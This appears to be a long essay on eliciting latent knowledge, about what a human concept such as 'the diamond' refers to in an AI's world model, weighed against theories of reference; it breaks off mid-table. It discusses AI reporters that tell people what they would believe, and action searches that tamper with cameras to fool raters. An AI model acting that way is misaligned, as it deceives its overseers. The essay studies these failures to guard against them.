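# What a human concept refers to in an AI's world model: standards based on description, inferential role and structure

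## The problem: asking about diamonds in a model that has no diamonds

Ontology identification is the problem of matching the concepts people use to describe the world with the variables an AI system uses to model it. A system that learns to predict camera images builds a world model, a set of variables and relations from which it computes what it will observe next. The things, properties and variables in this model are its ontology. That ontology need not resemble the human one, because engineers reward good predictions, and variables that no person has ever named may predict well. People will still want to ask the system about diamonds and chairs, and before they can call an answer right, they must settle what in the system's model the question is about. Philosophers call what a word or concept picks out its referent, and they have argued for more than a century about how words get their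 referents. Here the concept is human, and the candidates for its referent are variables in a machine or functions of those variables.

Much of the current discussion goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In it, a building called the SmartVault uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the actuators combine in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so an AI operates them. The central part of the AI is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate these forecasts, engineers train another model to imitate the ratings, and the system searches many action sequences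 for one whose predicted footage that model rates highly.

An action sequence gets a good rating if it leaves the diamond on its pedestal, but also if it swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. Adding cameras makes such tricks harder, but a sufficiently powerful search may find ways to fool those too. Christiano and his co-authors would rather not have to protect the diamond from their own security system.

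They hope the predictor has computed more than the footage shows. If it correctly forecasts that the screen will keep showing a diamond after a thief has hacked the camera, its computation must take account of the hack somewhere. They therefore attach a reporter to the predictor's internal state, a second output that takes a question in ordinary language ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?") and returns an answer. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is their name for the task of making these answers reflect what the predictor has computed.

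### Inference in a Bayes net

To discuss the reporter at all, one needs some picture of the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues suppose that it is a Bayes net (short for Bayesian network), a diagram of variables joined by arrows, without loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable comes with a table that gives the probability of its values for every setting of the variables that point to it, its "parents". Multiplying the right entry from each table gives the probability of one complete state of affairs:

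Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables, ruling out every state that conflicts with them, and rescaling the remaining probabilities so they add up to one.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a thief takes the diamond from a vault with probability 0.1. A thief who takes it also fakes the camera picture half of the time, and nobody fakes it otherwise. The picture shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has faked the picture. The diamond is therefore there and visible with probability 0.9, stolen with a faked picture with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and stolen with an empty picture with probability 0.05. If the picture shows a diamond, the last case is ruled out, and the probability that the diamond is gone is 0.05 / 0.95, a little over 5 percent. A person whose net had no variable for fakery would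 infer from the same picture that the diamond was certainly there.

The SmartVault's predictor does the same on a much larger scale. It fixes the first stretch of video and the actions, infers a joint distribution over everything else, and reads off a forecast for the second stretch. Its variables could be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on one wire. The person who answers questions about the footage also has a Bayes net, but with different variables.

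Christiano and colleagues concede that real networks will be messier than this, mixing heuristics, correlations and special-purpose models. They keep the simple picture because they want a training method that works whatever the predictor turns out to be like, so it must also work in this simple case. They also see no reason why a messier predictor should make an honest reporter easier to get.

### Two reporters

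For each variable in the human's net, a direct translator has a function that computes its value from the predictor's variables. It applies these functions to the state the predictor has inferred, fills in the human's net with the results, and uses that net to answer questions. If the predictor has inferred that the diamond was stolen and the picture faked, the human's variable for the diamond's location is set to "gone", however convincing the picture looks.

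A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, from the predictor. It then works out what a human would conclude from them and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree wherever a person watching the video would get things right, and disagree once the tampering is good enough to fool that person. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prefer the term "evaluation simulator", since the reporter need not be copying a person.

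### Translations that nobody disputes

Suppose the human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. Christiano and colleagues translate from the predictor's variables to the human's with a short loop that goes through the points, checks which of the human's options the diamond's coordinates fall under, and sets the human's variable to that option.

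This is clearly right because the example leaves out most of the difficulty. "Diamond" is already among the values that the predictor's variables can take, so the function has little left to do except find the right location. Even that is harder than it looks, because a robber's pack moves and the function has to find the pack as well. If the predictor's variables recorded only which atoms were where, the function would also have to pick out the arrangements of atoms that count as a diamond.

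Their appendix on the Game of Life takes that further step. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, which change together by fixed rules according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor's variables are the cells. The humans of this world see only counts of live cells in large blocks of the grid. From the way the counts change, they have come to believe in several kinds of object, such as a size-4 object that keeps still, a size-3 object that moves back and forth, and a size-5 object that moves diagonally. These objects correspond to precise patterns of cells. To find the probability that a size-5 object is at some place at some time, the direct translator looks up its pattern and adds up the predictor's probabilities for all the histories of the grid that have the pattern there at that time. The human simulator works out the counts that people would see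 and infers the probability from those counts as they would.

The translation works cleanly for five of the seven kinds in the human table. The other two, "active" and "stable", are catch-alls for confusing observations. Active things grow and shrink at random, so no single pattern of cells could be the translation of "active".

In these examples we know the right translation because the same people wrote both models. Test problems for ELK methods get their right answers in a similar way. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the diamond in a few lines of program code. The vault is a list of objects, which one piece of code protects and another robs. Three measurements record the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed list contains the word "Diamond". A hard rock and some rewritten measuring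 code can make all three come out positive after the diamond has gone. By definition, the diamond is safe if and only if a Diamond object is still in the list when both pieces of code have run. A trained network has no such definition, because nobody wrote its variables.

### How the two models might differ

The easiest mismatch to imagine is one where the AI's physics is more fundamental than ours. People think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI's variables describe atoms, or people have the standard model of particle physics and the AI has vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this useful for generating examples, though they doubt that real mismatches will look like this. In such a case, the diamond would be a function of very many variables, perhaps an extremely long one, but there is every reason to think that the AI's model contains the information needed to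 identify it.

An AI's variables might also be coarser than ours. The AI could make long-range predictions from principles about memes and sociology, without representing what any individual wants or believes. A translator asked about one person's beliefs would then have to infer them from the coarse variables, and no function can recover a detail missing from its inputs. Christiano and colleagues still expect a translation to be possible, since such an AI should be good at predicting what individual people say. But what people say is an observation, and a reporter that has to rely on predicted observations is already partway to being a human simulator.

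They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the machine's variables are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. They guess that such a model might, for example, interweave rules of thumb about how to reason with beliefs about objects, or use a web of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy. Their main evidence is the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but not many others. Recent models are still hard to interpret. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, calls GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic".

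Throughout their report, Christiano and colleagues assume that a correct translation exists. They reason that both nets predict well, and that each must do so because of some real correspondence between it and the world, so one can go from the predictor's variables to reality and then from reality to the human's variables. They admit in a note that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do" and no general reason to expect that the functions exist. The intuition is fair, but it takes for granted the correspondence between human concepts and reality, which is exactly what a theory of reference is supposed to explain.

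One of their borderline cases suggests what they would accept. Suppose the AI's variables describe fields in constant flux, and someone asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. They want the answer to be yes, although nothing in the fields has stayed the same, because in the human's model "it is the same chair" explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If somebody has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, the explanation is different, and "nothing has happened to it" is a false answer. So the right translation depends on how the concept helps explain what people observe. Philosophers would call this explanatory function the concept's role, the pattern of inferences or causal relations that characterises it, and several of the theories below start from there.

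### Standards and methods

Translation raises three separate questions: what makes a translation correct, how to find a correct one in a given network, and how to train a reporter that uses it. An answer to one may be of little help with the others. A standard answers the first question, and a method answers either of the other two. The theories of reference, reduction and causal structure that follow are candidates for a standard, even where they also suggest a way to search or a target for training.

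Most work on ELK has been about training. Christiano and colleagues mostly propose ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that are complex or use a lot of computation, and then construct cases in which each proposal fails. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the people or mechanisms grading the answers would make mistakes anywhere outside training, feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest reporter, even when every grade given in training is correct.

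Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty shows where the question of a standard arises. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, in the agent's own model and given what it has observed, no other value of Y is more probable than y. This definition applies only if Y is a variable in the agent's model. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers have the same variables, and acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside. Without that assumption, if the agent's model has no variable for diamonds, the definition can't classify an answer about them as honest or dishonest, because there are no probabilities to compare.

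ARC's current programme is also mostly about method. Christiano describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour in training, use them to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and use those predictions to define a better training objective. He puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10 percent. He does suggest the start of a standard in a footnote, where he writes that an explanation of the regularities people observe might allow an objective that refers to the causes of those regularities. He adds that ARC has not spent much time on this recently.

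We need a standard for correct translation to justify trusting a training method, even though we can refute one without it. Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear whether a better philosophical grip on translation is necessary, which was reasonable for their purposes in 2021. Refuting a method takes only one case in which the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, such as "the diamond is safe" when a thief has it. But the failure of other methods is no reason to trust one that has not yet failed. Christiano and colleagues face this problem when they imagine people receiving a Bayes net that predicts very well but contains none of the familiar variables. They suggest that the true correspondence might "click into place", but they are not satisfied with that. They want a description of how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any net, and that description would be or contain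 a standard.

### Three ways for a standard to fail

A standard for what a human concept refers to in a machine's world model should accept the right candidate and reject the others, but it may accept too many. Suppose the standard is agreement with human judgment in every case people have been able to check. A function that tracks the diamond passes, but so does one that tracks it until some future date and returns nonsense afterwards. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it answers "banana". They expect ordinary training techniques to weed out something so silly, and they are probably right, but then it is the training that rules it out, not the standard. As long as several candidates pass and disagree about new cases, the question about the diamond has no definite answer.

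A standard may also pick out the wrong candidate. In the vault, the obvious rival to the diamond is the variable for what a person watching the footage will believe about the diamond. This variable can match the concept's role closely enough that a standard based only on roles would select it. This failure is more dangerous in practice because the result is definite and nothing about it looks wrong.

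It may also be that nothing in the model meets a given standard, because human concepts come with beliefs, some of which are false. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes the flu, and who question an AI whose model contains viruses. Nothing in that model does everything these people believe miasma does, though their beliefs are partly right. If ten guests fall ill with the flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to confirm that miasma was present, and to deny it if the guests were poisoned instead. They regard the case as a philosophical problem and don't pursue it further. A looser standard, which counted the virus as close enough to miasma, would give the answers they want, but it would also admit more candidates, possibly including the one that tracks what people believe. The concept of diamond has less of this problem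 than miasma only to the extent that people's beliefs about diamonds are closer to the truth.

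## Reference by description and by a cluster of descriptions

The oldest candidate for a standard starts from what people believe about the thing they are talking about. The vault's owner believes that her diamond sits on the pedestal, that it is very hard, and so on, and her word refers to whatever those beliefs are true of. Philosophers usually trace this view to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, who applied it to proper names such as "Aristotle". In its simplest form it is a condition with a single description:

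A name N, as a speaker uses it, refers to x if and only if x is the only thing that satisfies the description D that the speaker associates with N.

If someone uses "Napoleon" as short for "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo", the name refers to whoever fits that description. The owner's phrase "the diamond" works much like a name, since she uses it for one particular stone.

Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, turned many philosophers against the description theory of names, but in them he calls the arguments for the theory very powerful. The theory explains how we can refer to people we could never point at. It also explains why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was news to astronomers. Both names refer to Venus, but one goes with "the star we see in the evening" and the other with "the star we see in the morning". And when historians ask whether Moses existed, they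 seem to be asking whether anybody fits what we associate with the name.

Frege noted that one person may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil, and another as the teacher of Alexander the Great. If the name simply meant "the teacher of Alexander", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be a tautology, but it is a historical claim that could turn out to be false. The owner's question would have the same problem if "the diamond" meant "the stone on the pedestal". The diamond would then be on the pedestal whenever exactly one stone was there, even if a thief had replaced the original with a different stone.

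### The cluster theory

John Searle's article "Proper Names" (1958) is the standard source for a repair to the description theory. Searle asked whether names have a logical connection with characteristics of the things they name, and answered "yes, in a loose sort of way" (quoted in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity*, 2012). On this view, a speaker associates a family of descriptions with a name, and the name refers to whatever satisfies enough of them, so any single description can turn out false without the name losing its referent.

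Kripke spells the theory out as six theses about a speaker A and a name X:

1. There is a cluster of properties that belong to X in A's opinion.
2. A believes that one of these properties, or several together, single out one individual.
3. If one object alone satisfies most of the properties, or a weighted most, X refers to that object.
4. If the vote yields no such object, X does not refer.
5. A knows a priori, without needing evidence from experience, that if X exists, X has most of the properties.
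6. It is a necessary truth that if X exists, X has most of the properties.

Kripke adds the condition that the properties must not themselves depend on the notion of reference in a way that cannot be eliminated. "Socrates is the man I call 'Socrates'" fails this condition because it identifies the man I refer to only as the man I refer to. Kripke accepts thesis 1, which he treats as a definition, and rejects the other five. Thesis 6 belongs to the theory only if the cluster gives the name's meaning, and not if it only determines what the name refers to.

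The vote in thesis 3 is easy to write down. Let sᵢ(x) be 1 if x satisfies the i-th description and 0 if it does not, and let the weights wᵢ be zero or positive and add up to 1. Then

score(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

and the name refers to x if x is the only object whose score is above one half. Kripke compares the descriptions to shareholders, some with more stock than others and some with no vote at all. With a single description, the formula reduces to the simple theory. A looser rule would choose the highest score even if it is below one half.

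### A gem and its replica

Suppose a thief has stolen the real diamond and left a glass replica on the pedestal. The owner associates five descriptions with "the diamond". The table gives each description's score for both objects, along with two invented sets of weights.

| Description | Gem | Replica | Equal weights | Weights that favour appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the pedestal | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
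| what the camera shows | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| scratches glass | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| made of carbon | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| the stone the jeweller certified | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Score of the gem** | | | **0.6** | **0.4** |
| **Score of the replica** | | | **0.4** | **0.6** |

With equal weights, "the diamond" refers to the gem, and the true answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is no. With the other weights, it refers to the replica, and the true answer is yes. If the pedestal and the camera together carry exactly half the weight, the two objects tie, and by thesis 4 "the diamond" in the owner's question refers to nothing.

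What the word refers to therefore depends on the weights, and Kripke complains that a theory of this kind has to specify them. P. F. Strawson, another defender of the cluster theory, weighted every property equally. But the result then depends on how the properties are counted. If the owner installs three more cameras, and each contributes its own "what this camera shows", there are eight descriptions and the replica satisfies five of them. Installing the cameras would therefore make her word refer to the replica.

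The owner has not decided on the weights herself. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose discussion of Moses is an ancestor of the cluster theory, asked whether he had ever decided how much of the Bible story would have to be false before he gave up saying that Moses existed, and plainly he had not. The owner's ordinary use of the word doesn't reveal any hidden weights either, because before the theft all five descriptions are true of the gem, so it scores 1 whatever the weights are.

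We could describe the theft to her and ask whether the diamond is still there. She would say no, which shows that the last three descriptions together outweigh the first two. With many such cases, we could fit the weights quite closely. But then her verdicts determine the reference, and the weights only record them. The weights are useful only if they also give the right answer in cases too complicated for her to judge, which are the cases she wanted an AI for. The cluster theory gives no reason to believe that a weighted sum would do this.

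### What might have happened

Kripke's modal argument, which is about what is possible and what is necessary, runs as follows:

1. If "Aristotle" means "the person with most of these properties", then it is a necessary truth that Aristotle, if he existed, had most of them.
2. But Aristotle might have died young or never gone into philosophy. We would describe that as a situation in which Aristotle did none of the things he is famous for, and not as one in which he did not exist.
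3. So "Aristotle" does not mean "the person with most of these properties".

Adding descriptions to the cluster doesn't solve the problem. Searle had suggested that Aristotle must have at least one of the properties that people commonly attribute to him, but Kripke answers that Aristotle might have lacked them all. Kripke argues that names are rigid designators, meaning that we use a name for the same individual even when we talk about how things might have gone.

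Descriptivists can reasonably reply that a description may settle which thing a name refers to without being what the name means. In Kripke's own example, if the astronomer Leverrier introduced "Neptune" as the name for whatever unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of certain others, he could still believe that an earlier collision might have sent Neptune elsewhere, so that it disturbed nothing. They can also rigidify the description, which means tying it to the actual world. "The person who actually taught Alexander" then picks out the same man even in a story where he never taught anybody. Kripke doubts that ordinary English descriptions work like this, but he allows that logicians can usefully define an operator that makes them do so. He also concedes that the modal argument counts only against thesis 6. But descriptivists lose their neat account of existence claims, because "Moses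 did not exist" can no longer mean that nobody did what the Bible relates of him.

A similar problem arises when a predictor compares many possible futures. If we apply the owner's descriptions afresh in each future, then in the futures with a swap, some of the descriptions will fit the replica, and the answer will depend on the weights. If we instead apply them once, at the start, when all five are true of the gem, and then follow that object through each future, we get the right answer whatever the weights. Rigidified descriptions have this advantage and take little extra work, but they assume that nobody swapped the stone before the starting point. They also assume that the predictor's model contains something that counts as the same stone from one moment to the next, and the earlier example of the chair made of fluctuating fields is a reason not to take that for granted.

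### Speakers who know too little

Many people who use a name cannot give a description that fits only its bearer. Someone might describe Richard Feynman as "a physicist or something", and most people can say of Cicero only that he was "a famous Roman orator". Both descriptions fit many people. If reference required a description that fits one individual, these speakers would be referring to nobody. Yet they can say false things about Feynman, and others can correct them, so they are evidently talking about him. Kripke concludes that theses 2 and 4 are false. Even a more specific description may fail because it is circular, as when someone identifies Einstein as the discoverer of relativity and relativity as Einstein's theory.

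Strawson had already replied in a footnote that a speaker can borrow a reference. By "Feynman" I might mean the man my colleague calls "Feynman", as long as the colleague, or someone further along, can identify him independently. Kripke thinks this is nearly right, but objects that it requires the speaker to know where she got the name. Suppose she learned "Cicero" from people talking about the orator, but misremembers and thinks she got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. On Strawson's account she refers to the spy. Kripke thinks she still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual route by which the name reached her.

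In Kripke's alternative picture, someone first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Kripke calls this a picture rather than a theory because he does not offer exact conditions for reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has a causal link to the emperor, but does not use the name to refer to him.

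A describer's ignorance is a bigger problem when the machine knows more than she does. A description that fits only one of the things a person knows of may fit several things in a richer model. The owner's five descriptions single out one object in her world, but a model with finer distinctions might contain the crystal, the crystal together with the film of grease on its surface, and the crystal without its outermost layer of atoms, all of which fit about equally well. For a question about theft it hardly matters which we choose, since a robber would take them all together. It matters more when the candidates are complicated functions of the predictor's variables that agree today and differ later. Among people, other speakers and the history of the word can break such ties. The description "the stone the jeweller certified" already relies on someone else in this way, since it leaves the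 choice to the jeweller. But this helps only if the predictor's model represents the jeweller and what the jeweller did.

### Speakers who are wrong

The best known of Kripke's objections concerns Kurt Gödel, who proved that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no suitable set of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers). Many people know nothing else about him. Kripke asks us to imagine that a man called Schmidt had actually done the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. The argument is then:

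1. On the cluster theory, a name refers to whichever single object satisfies most of what the speaker associates with it.
2. An ordinary speaker associates with "Gödel" only "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic".
3. In the story, the man who satisfies that description is Schmidt.
4. But the speaker who uses "Gödel" in the story is not referring to Schmidt. "We simply are not," says Kripke.
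5. So the cluster theory is false.

Some real cases resemble this one. Many people know Giuseppe Peano as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers that bear his name, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found them first. Some people think that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. The first belief may be true of Dedekind instead, and the second perhaps of nobody. Kripke uses Jonah as an example of a name that still refers when the descriptions fit nobody. He reports that biblical scholars think there was a real prophet behind the story, although they regard nearly everything in it as legend. If thesis 4 were true, they would be contradicting themselves.

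Kripke objects to the natural reply that the description should be "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". The public might learn the truth about Peano while one speaker keeps the old mistake, and that speaker would still be referring to Peano. He also thinks the reply is circular, since people can attribute a proof to Gödel only if they already refer to him. The same reply in the vault case would identify the diamond as whatever people take to be the diamond. A question about the diamond would then be a question about what people believe, and the human simulator would answer it correctly.

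Causal descriptivism is a more promising reply. It builds Kripke's picture into the description, so that "Gödel" refers to whoever stands at the origin of the chain through which the name reached the speaker. This gives the right referents for "Gödel", "Feynman" and "Peano". It also handles the case of the German spy, because the speaker need not remember the chain to refer to its origin. Kripke anticipated this kind of reply in a note, where he credits Robert Nozick with the point that if anyone states a correct theory of reference without using the notion of reference, there will trivially be a description that fits the referent, namely "the thing that meets the theory's conditions". He answers that this would be nothing like the descriptions Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind.

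The remaining disagreement is about whether the description helps fix the reference. If the causal chain fixes the reference even for speakers who have never thought about chains, a description of the chain seems unnecessary. A causal descriptivist can answer that speakers tacitly grasp the description, as their judgments about cases like Gödel's show. She still has to say which chains count, and Kripke's account helps her little because it relies on each speaker's intention to keep the same reference.

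For translation, though, I would give causal descriptivism more credit than its critics do. We are looking for a variable, or a function of variables, in a machine's model. Nobody has named that variable, so the history of naming connects the owner's word only to a stone. To use this history, we have to find the model's own representation of it and see what is at the beginning, so the history has to serve as a description. The advantage is that a model that represents the theft will also represent that the stone her word came from is different from the object that produces today's picture. But the description has to specify which point in the causal chain counts as the referent, because the chain also includes the mine the stone came from and the light, camera and screen between the stone and the word.

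Without some such clause, the argument from error applies to the vault example. The predictor knows that some of the owner's beliefs are false, so a standard that maximises fit with her beliefs will favour something else that they are true of. The more thoroughly the thief has deceived her, the better the replica will score.

### What people say about Gödel

Step 4 of the argument rests on a judgment about a story, which other people may not share. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) gave four such stories, two modeled on the Gödel case and two on the Jonah case, to undergraduates at Rutgers University in the United States and at the University of Hong Kong. In one, a student named John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem, and participants had to say whether John uses the name to talk about the person who really discovered it or the person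 who got hold of the manuscript. Each answer that agreed with Kripke's view earned a point, so scores on each pair of stories could range from 0 to 2. On the Gödel stories, the 31 Western participants averaged 1.13 and the 41 Chinese participants 0.63. On the Jonah stories, the Western participants averaged 1.23 and the Chinese participants 1.32, a difference that was not significant.

Machery and colleagues had predicted a gap because earlier work in psychology suggested that Westerners attend more to causes and East Asians more to similarity. They admit that their results do not show that this explains the gap. They mainly conclude that philosophers should not assume that everyone shares their intuitions. Even the Western students gave Kripke's answer only a little more than half of the time.

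On average, studies have continued to find a gap between Western and East Asian answers to the Gödel stories. *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 13 studies with 4,691 participants. In the studies that kept the original design, 55 percent of Western answers and 36 percent of East Asian answers agreed with Kripke. But results varied so much between studies that they could not reliably predict the size of the gap in a new one, and one of the included replications found no gap.

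Critics have also objected that the question "Who is John talking about?" is ambiguous. If two people see Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and ask what Jones is doing, they are in one sense talking about Smith, although "Jones" is still the name of Jones. The question might be asking whom John means or whom the name he uses refers to. When researchers reworded it to make clear whose point of view they meant, van Dongen and colleagues found that 66 percent of Western and 39 percent of East Asian answers agreed with Kripke, though this result came from only six versions of the story. Ding and Liu (2022) argue that participants might associate "Gödel" with the social fact that he has the credit for the proof, in which case a descriptivist could give the answer that the studies count as Kripke's. *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental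 semantics* (D'Agruma, 2024) examines their paper critically.

Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, argue that experiments should test how people use names, not their intuitions about reference. They had participants produce and judge sentences, and concluded that the results "count decisively against" the classical description theories. In one of their stories, students in Hong Kong credit Tsu Ch'ung Chih with an astronomical discovery that he had stolen. Of 31 Western participants, 81 percent accepted that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar, which is hard to explain if the name refers to the astronomer he stole it from.

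But Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, a paper forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, give reason to doubt that any of these stories measures what it should. They kept the form of the stories but replaced the names with words for tools and games. In one, students learn that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments really measure the spectrum of light. A tool's function plausibly settles what counts as that tool, so the supposedly causal answer should be rare. Yet in an experiment with 1,193 British participants, a clear majority gave that answer for ten of the twelve altered stories. They may simply have repeated what the narrator told them. The original Gödel story drew the causal answer from 74 percent of participants, against 49 and 31 percent for its two altered versions, so the method may still have some value.

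These studies weaken Kripke's objection as a report of what everybody thinks, but I doubt that they rescue the cluster theory. People who learn that Dedekind discovered the axioms say that Peano did not discover them, rather than that Peano turned out to be Dedekind. The surveys do matter for the proposal to fit the weights to people's verdicts, because different people, or the same people asked a differently worded question, would supply different weights.

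### Descriptions that need translating

To compute the scores in the table, we assumed that we could check whether something in the predictor's model is made of carbon or scratches glass. But these are human concepts too, and a model with no variable for diamonds may have none for carbon, glass or pedestals. Each of these would then need its own description before we could compute any scores.

Kripke's condition against circularity also applies when we use descriptions to find a concept in an AI's world model. He points out that if we identify Cicero as the man who denounced Catiline, and Catiline as the man whom Cicero denounced, we have picked out only some pair of people, one of whom denounced the other. Likewise, if we identify a diamond as what scratches glass, and glass as what a diamond scratches, the descriptions fit any pair of things in the model where one scratches the other, and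 we still have to translate "scratches".

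## Reference by inferential role

Defenders of conceptual-role semantics accept circular definitions, such as defining diamonds by glass and glass by diamonds. They hold that a concept gets its content from its connections with other concepts, perception and action, so nobody has to define diamonds before glass. A variable in a machine's model would be about diamonds if it had the same place among the machine's variables as "diamond" has among the owner's beliefs.

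The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of a person who has the concept of a vixen if she is prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. Wilfrid Sellars, who gave the first systematic version of the theory, also allowed for steps that start or end outside language. When the vault's owner sees a sparkle on her screen and concludes that the diamond is there, she makes what Sellars called a language-entry move. When she calls the police because she has concluded that the diamond is gone, she makes a language-departure move.

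The rival view is that a concept is about whatever typically causes people to apply it. Sellars and others objected that this would credit a thermostat with the concept of heat. Someone who has the concept of red not only responds to red things but also knows that what is red all over is coloured and isn't blue. The same objection applies to a search for the diamond in a network. A variable that goes up whenever the diamond is present may be only a good detector, and a role theorist would ask how the rest of the network uses it in inference.

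A symbol's conceptual role consists of only those causes and effects of the symbol that matter to inference, decision and the like. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares this to the culinary role of herring, which is what remains when we ignore everything about herring that has no bearing on human dining. Suppose a symbol in someone's head connects "Felix is a cat" with "Felix is an animal". The symbol means "if … then" if, among other things, adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to produce "Felix is not a cat". We could in principle look for that pattern in a machine without knowing beforehand what any of its symbols mean.

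### Roles that stop at the skin

Block imagines a teenager on Earth and her exact duplicate on a distant planet, each a fan of a singer called Michael Jackson. The singers are different people, but no fan could tell them apart. Both girls think "Michael Jackson struts", and the thought leads both to have the same further thoughts and to go to a ticket office. But if the second singer can't strut and a stuntman does it for him, the first girl's thought is true and the second girl's is false. So what goes on inside their heads does not determine whom they are thinking about.

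Block's roles are "short-armed", meaning that they begin with sensory signals and end with bodily movements, so the two girls' concepts have the same role. He therefore adds a second factor, a relation between what is in the head and things in the world, which might be the kind of causal chain that Kripke described. Gilbert Harman, another defender of the theory, used a single "long-armed" role that includes the objects people perceive and handle. For Harman, something is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red things.

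Harman's long-armed roles, which extend beyond the body into the world, need some adjusting. Suppose an astronaut lands in a liquid on another planet that only looks like water and radios home that she is surrounded by water. Her perceptions and actions now involve the other liquid, yet her message seems false. Harman replied that what counts is the normal context in which she uses the word. For people who can't tell elms from beeches, he included the experts who can. Block suspects that these adjustments amount to a theory of reference under another name. The part of Harman's roles inside the body is Block's first factor. If the part outside is an ordinary theory of reference, the two philosophers disagree only about words.

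For Block, a name's inner role determines how its referent gets fixed, and the surroundings then determine what the referent is. Kripke's examples persuade us because we go on using a name for the same person even if he did none of the things we associate with him. That is a fact about how we reason with names, so it is part of their inner role. If a causal theory of names is right, it is right because of this fact.

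A short-armed role stops at the camera, so it leaves out the space between the diamond and the camera, where the thief interferes. Jerry Fodor made a related complaint about an early role theory. If "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" meant "look for that sentence in a certain library book", it would not be a question about Napoleon. Similarly, if "Is the diamond there?" meant "see whether the screen shows one", the owner would be asking about her screen. A long-armed role would include the diamond itself. But to check whether a machine's variable has that role, we have to know what the variable does when the diamond is gone and the picture falsely shows it in place, and for that we need an independent way to find out where the diamond is. We have one in a laboratory test, but the owner of a real vault would want to rely on the machine to find out.

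### Roles as conditional probabilities

The most precise version of a short-armed role comes from Hartry Field. As Block reports it, two sentences A and B have the same role if and only if

Pr(A | C) = Pr(B | C) for every other sentence C

where the probabilities are one person's degrees of belief. Block thinks this falls short in a few ways. It does not describe how people come up with new hypotheses, and the numbers are not quite causes. It is also far from how anybody reasons, since by Harman's count a person with thirty pieces of possible evidence would need about a billion conditional probabilities. Block leaves it open whether a role should reflect ideal reasoning or what people really do, which would include the gambler's fallacy.

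A Bayes net greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. If there are thirty yes-or-no variables and each has at most three parents, the tables need no more than 30 × 8 = 240 entries. A Bayes net also makes roles local. Once we know the values of a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents, learning the value of any other variable in the net adds no information about it. If we call these its neighbours, the variable's role is its probability given each combination of their values. This role covers what to infer from what, but not what would happen if somebody intervened to change the variable, which is a matter of its causal role.

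Field's definition compares two sentences in one person's head. To compare the owner's variable with a machine's, we also need to know which of the machine's variables correspond to the neighbours.

### A lock, a diamond and an alarm

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the owner and the machine agree about which variables stand for the lock and the alarm. The owner thinks the lock is broken with probability 0.2, and that the diamond is gone with probability 0.4 if the lock is broken and 0.025 if it is intact. The alarm sounds in 80 percent of thefts and never otherwise. She believes the alarm depends only on whether the diamond is gone, so once she knows that, learning the state of the lock would not change the probability she gives to the alarm sounding.

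Two machines each have one candidate for what a person's concept "the diamond is gone" refers to. The first machine's candidate, X, is a function of the positions of many atoms, and the second machine's is Y. Both machines' estimates of how often the lock is broken match hers.

| Probability | Owner | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| gone, if the lock is broken | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
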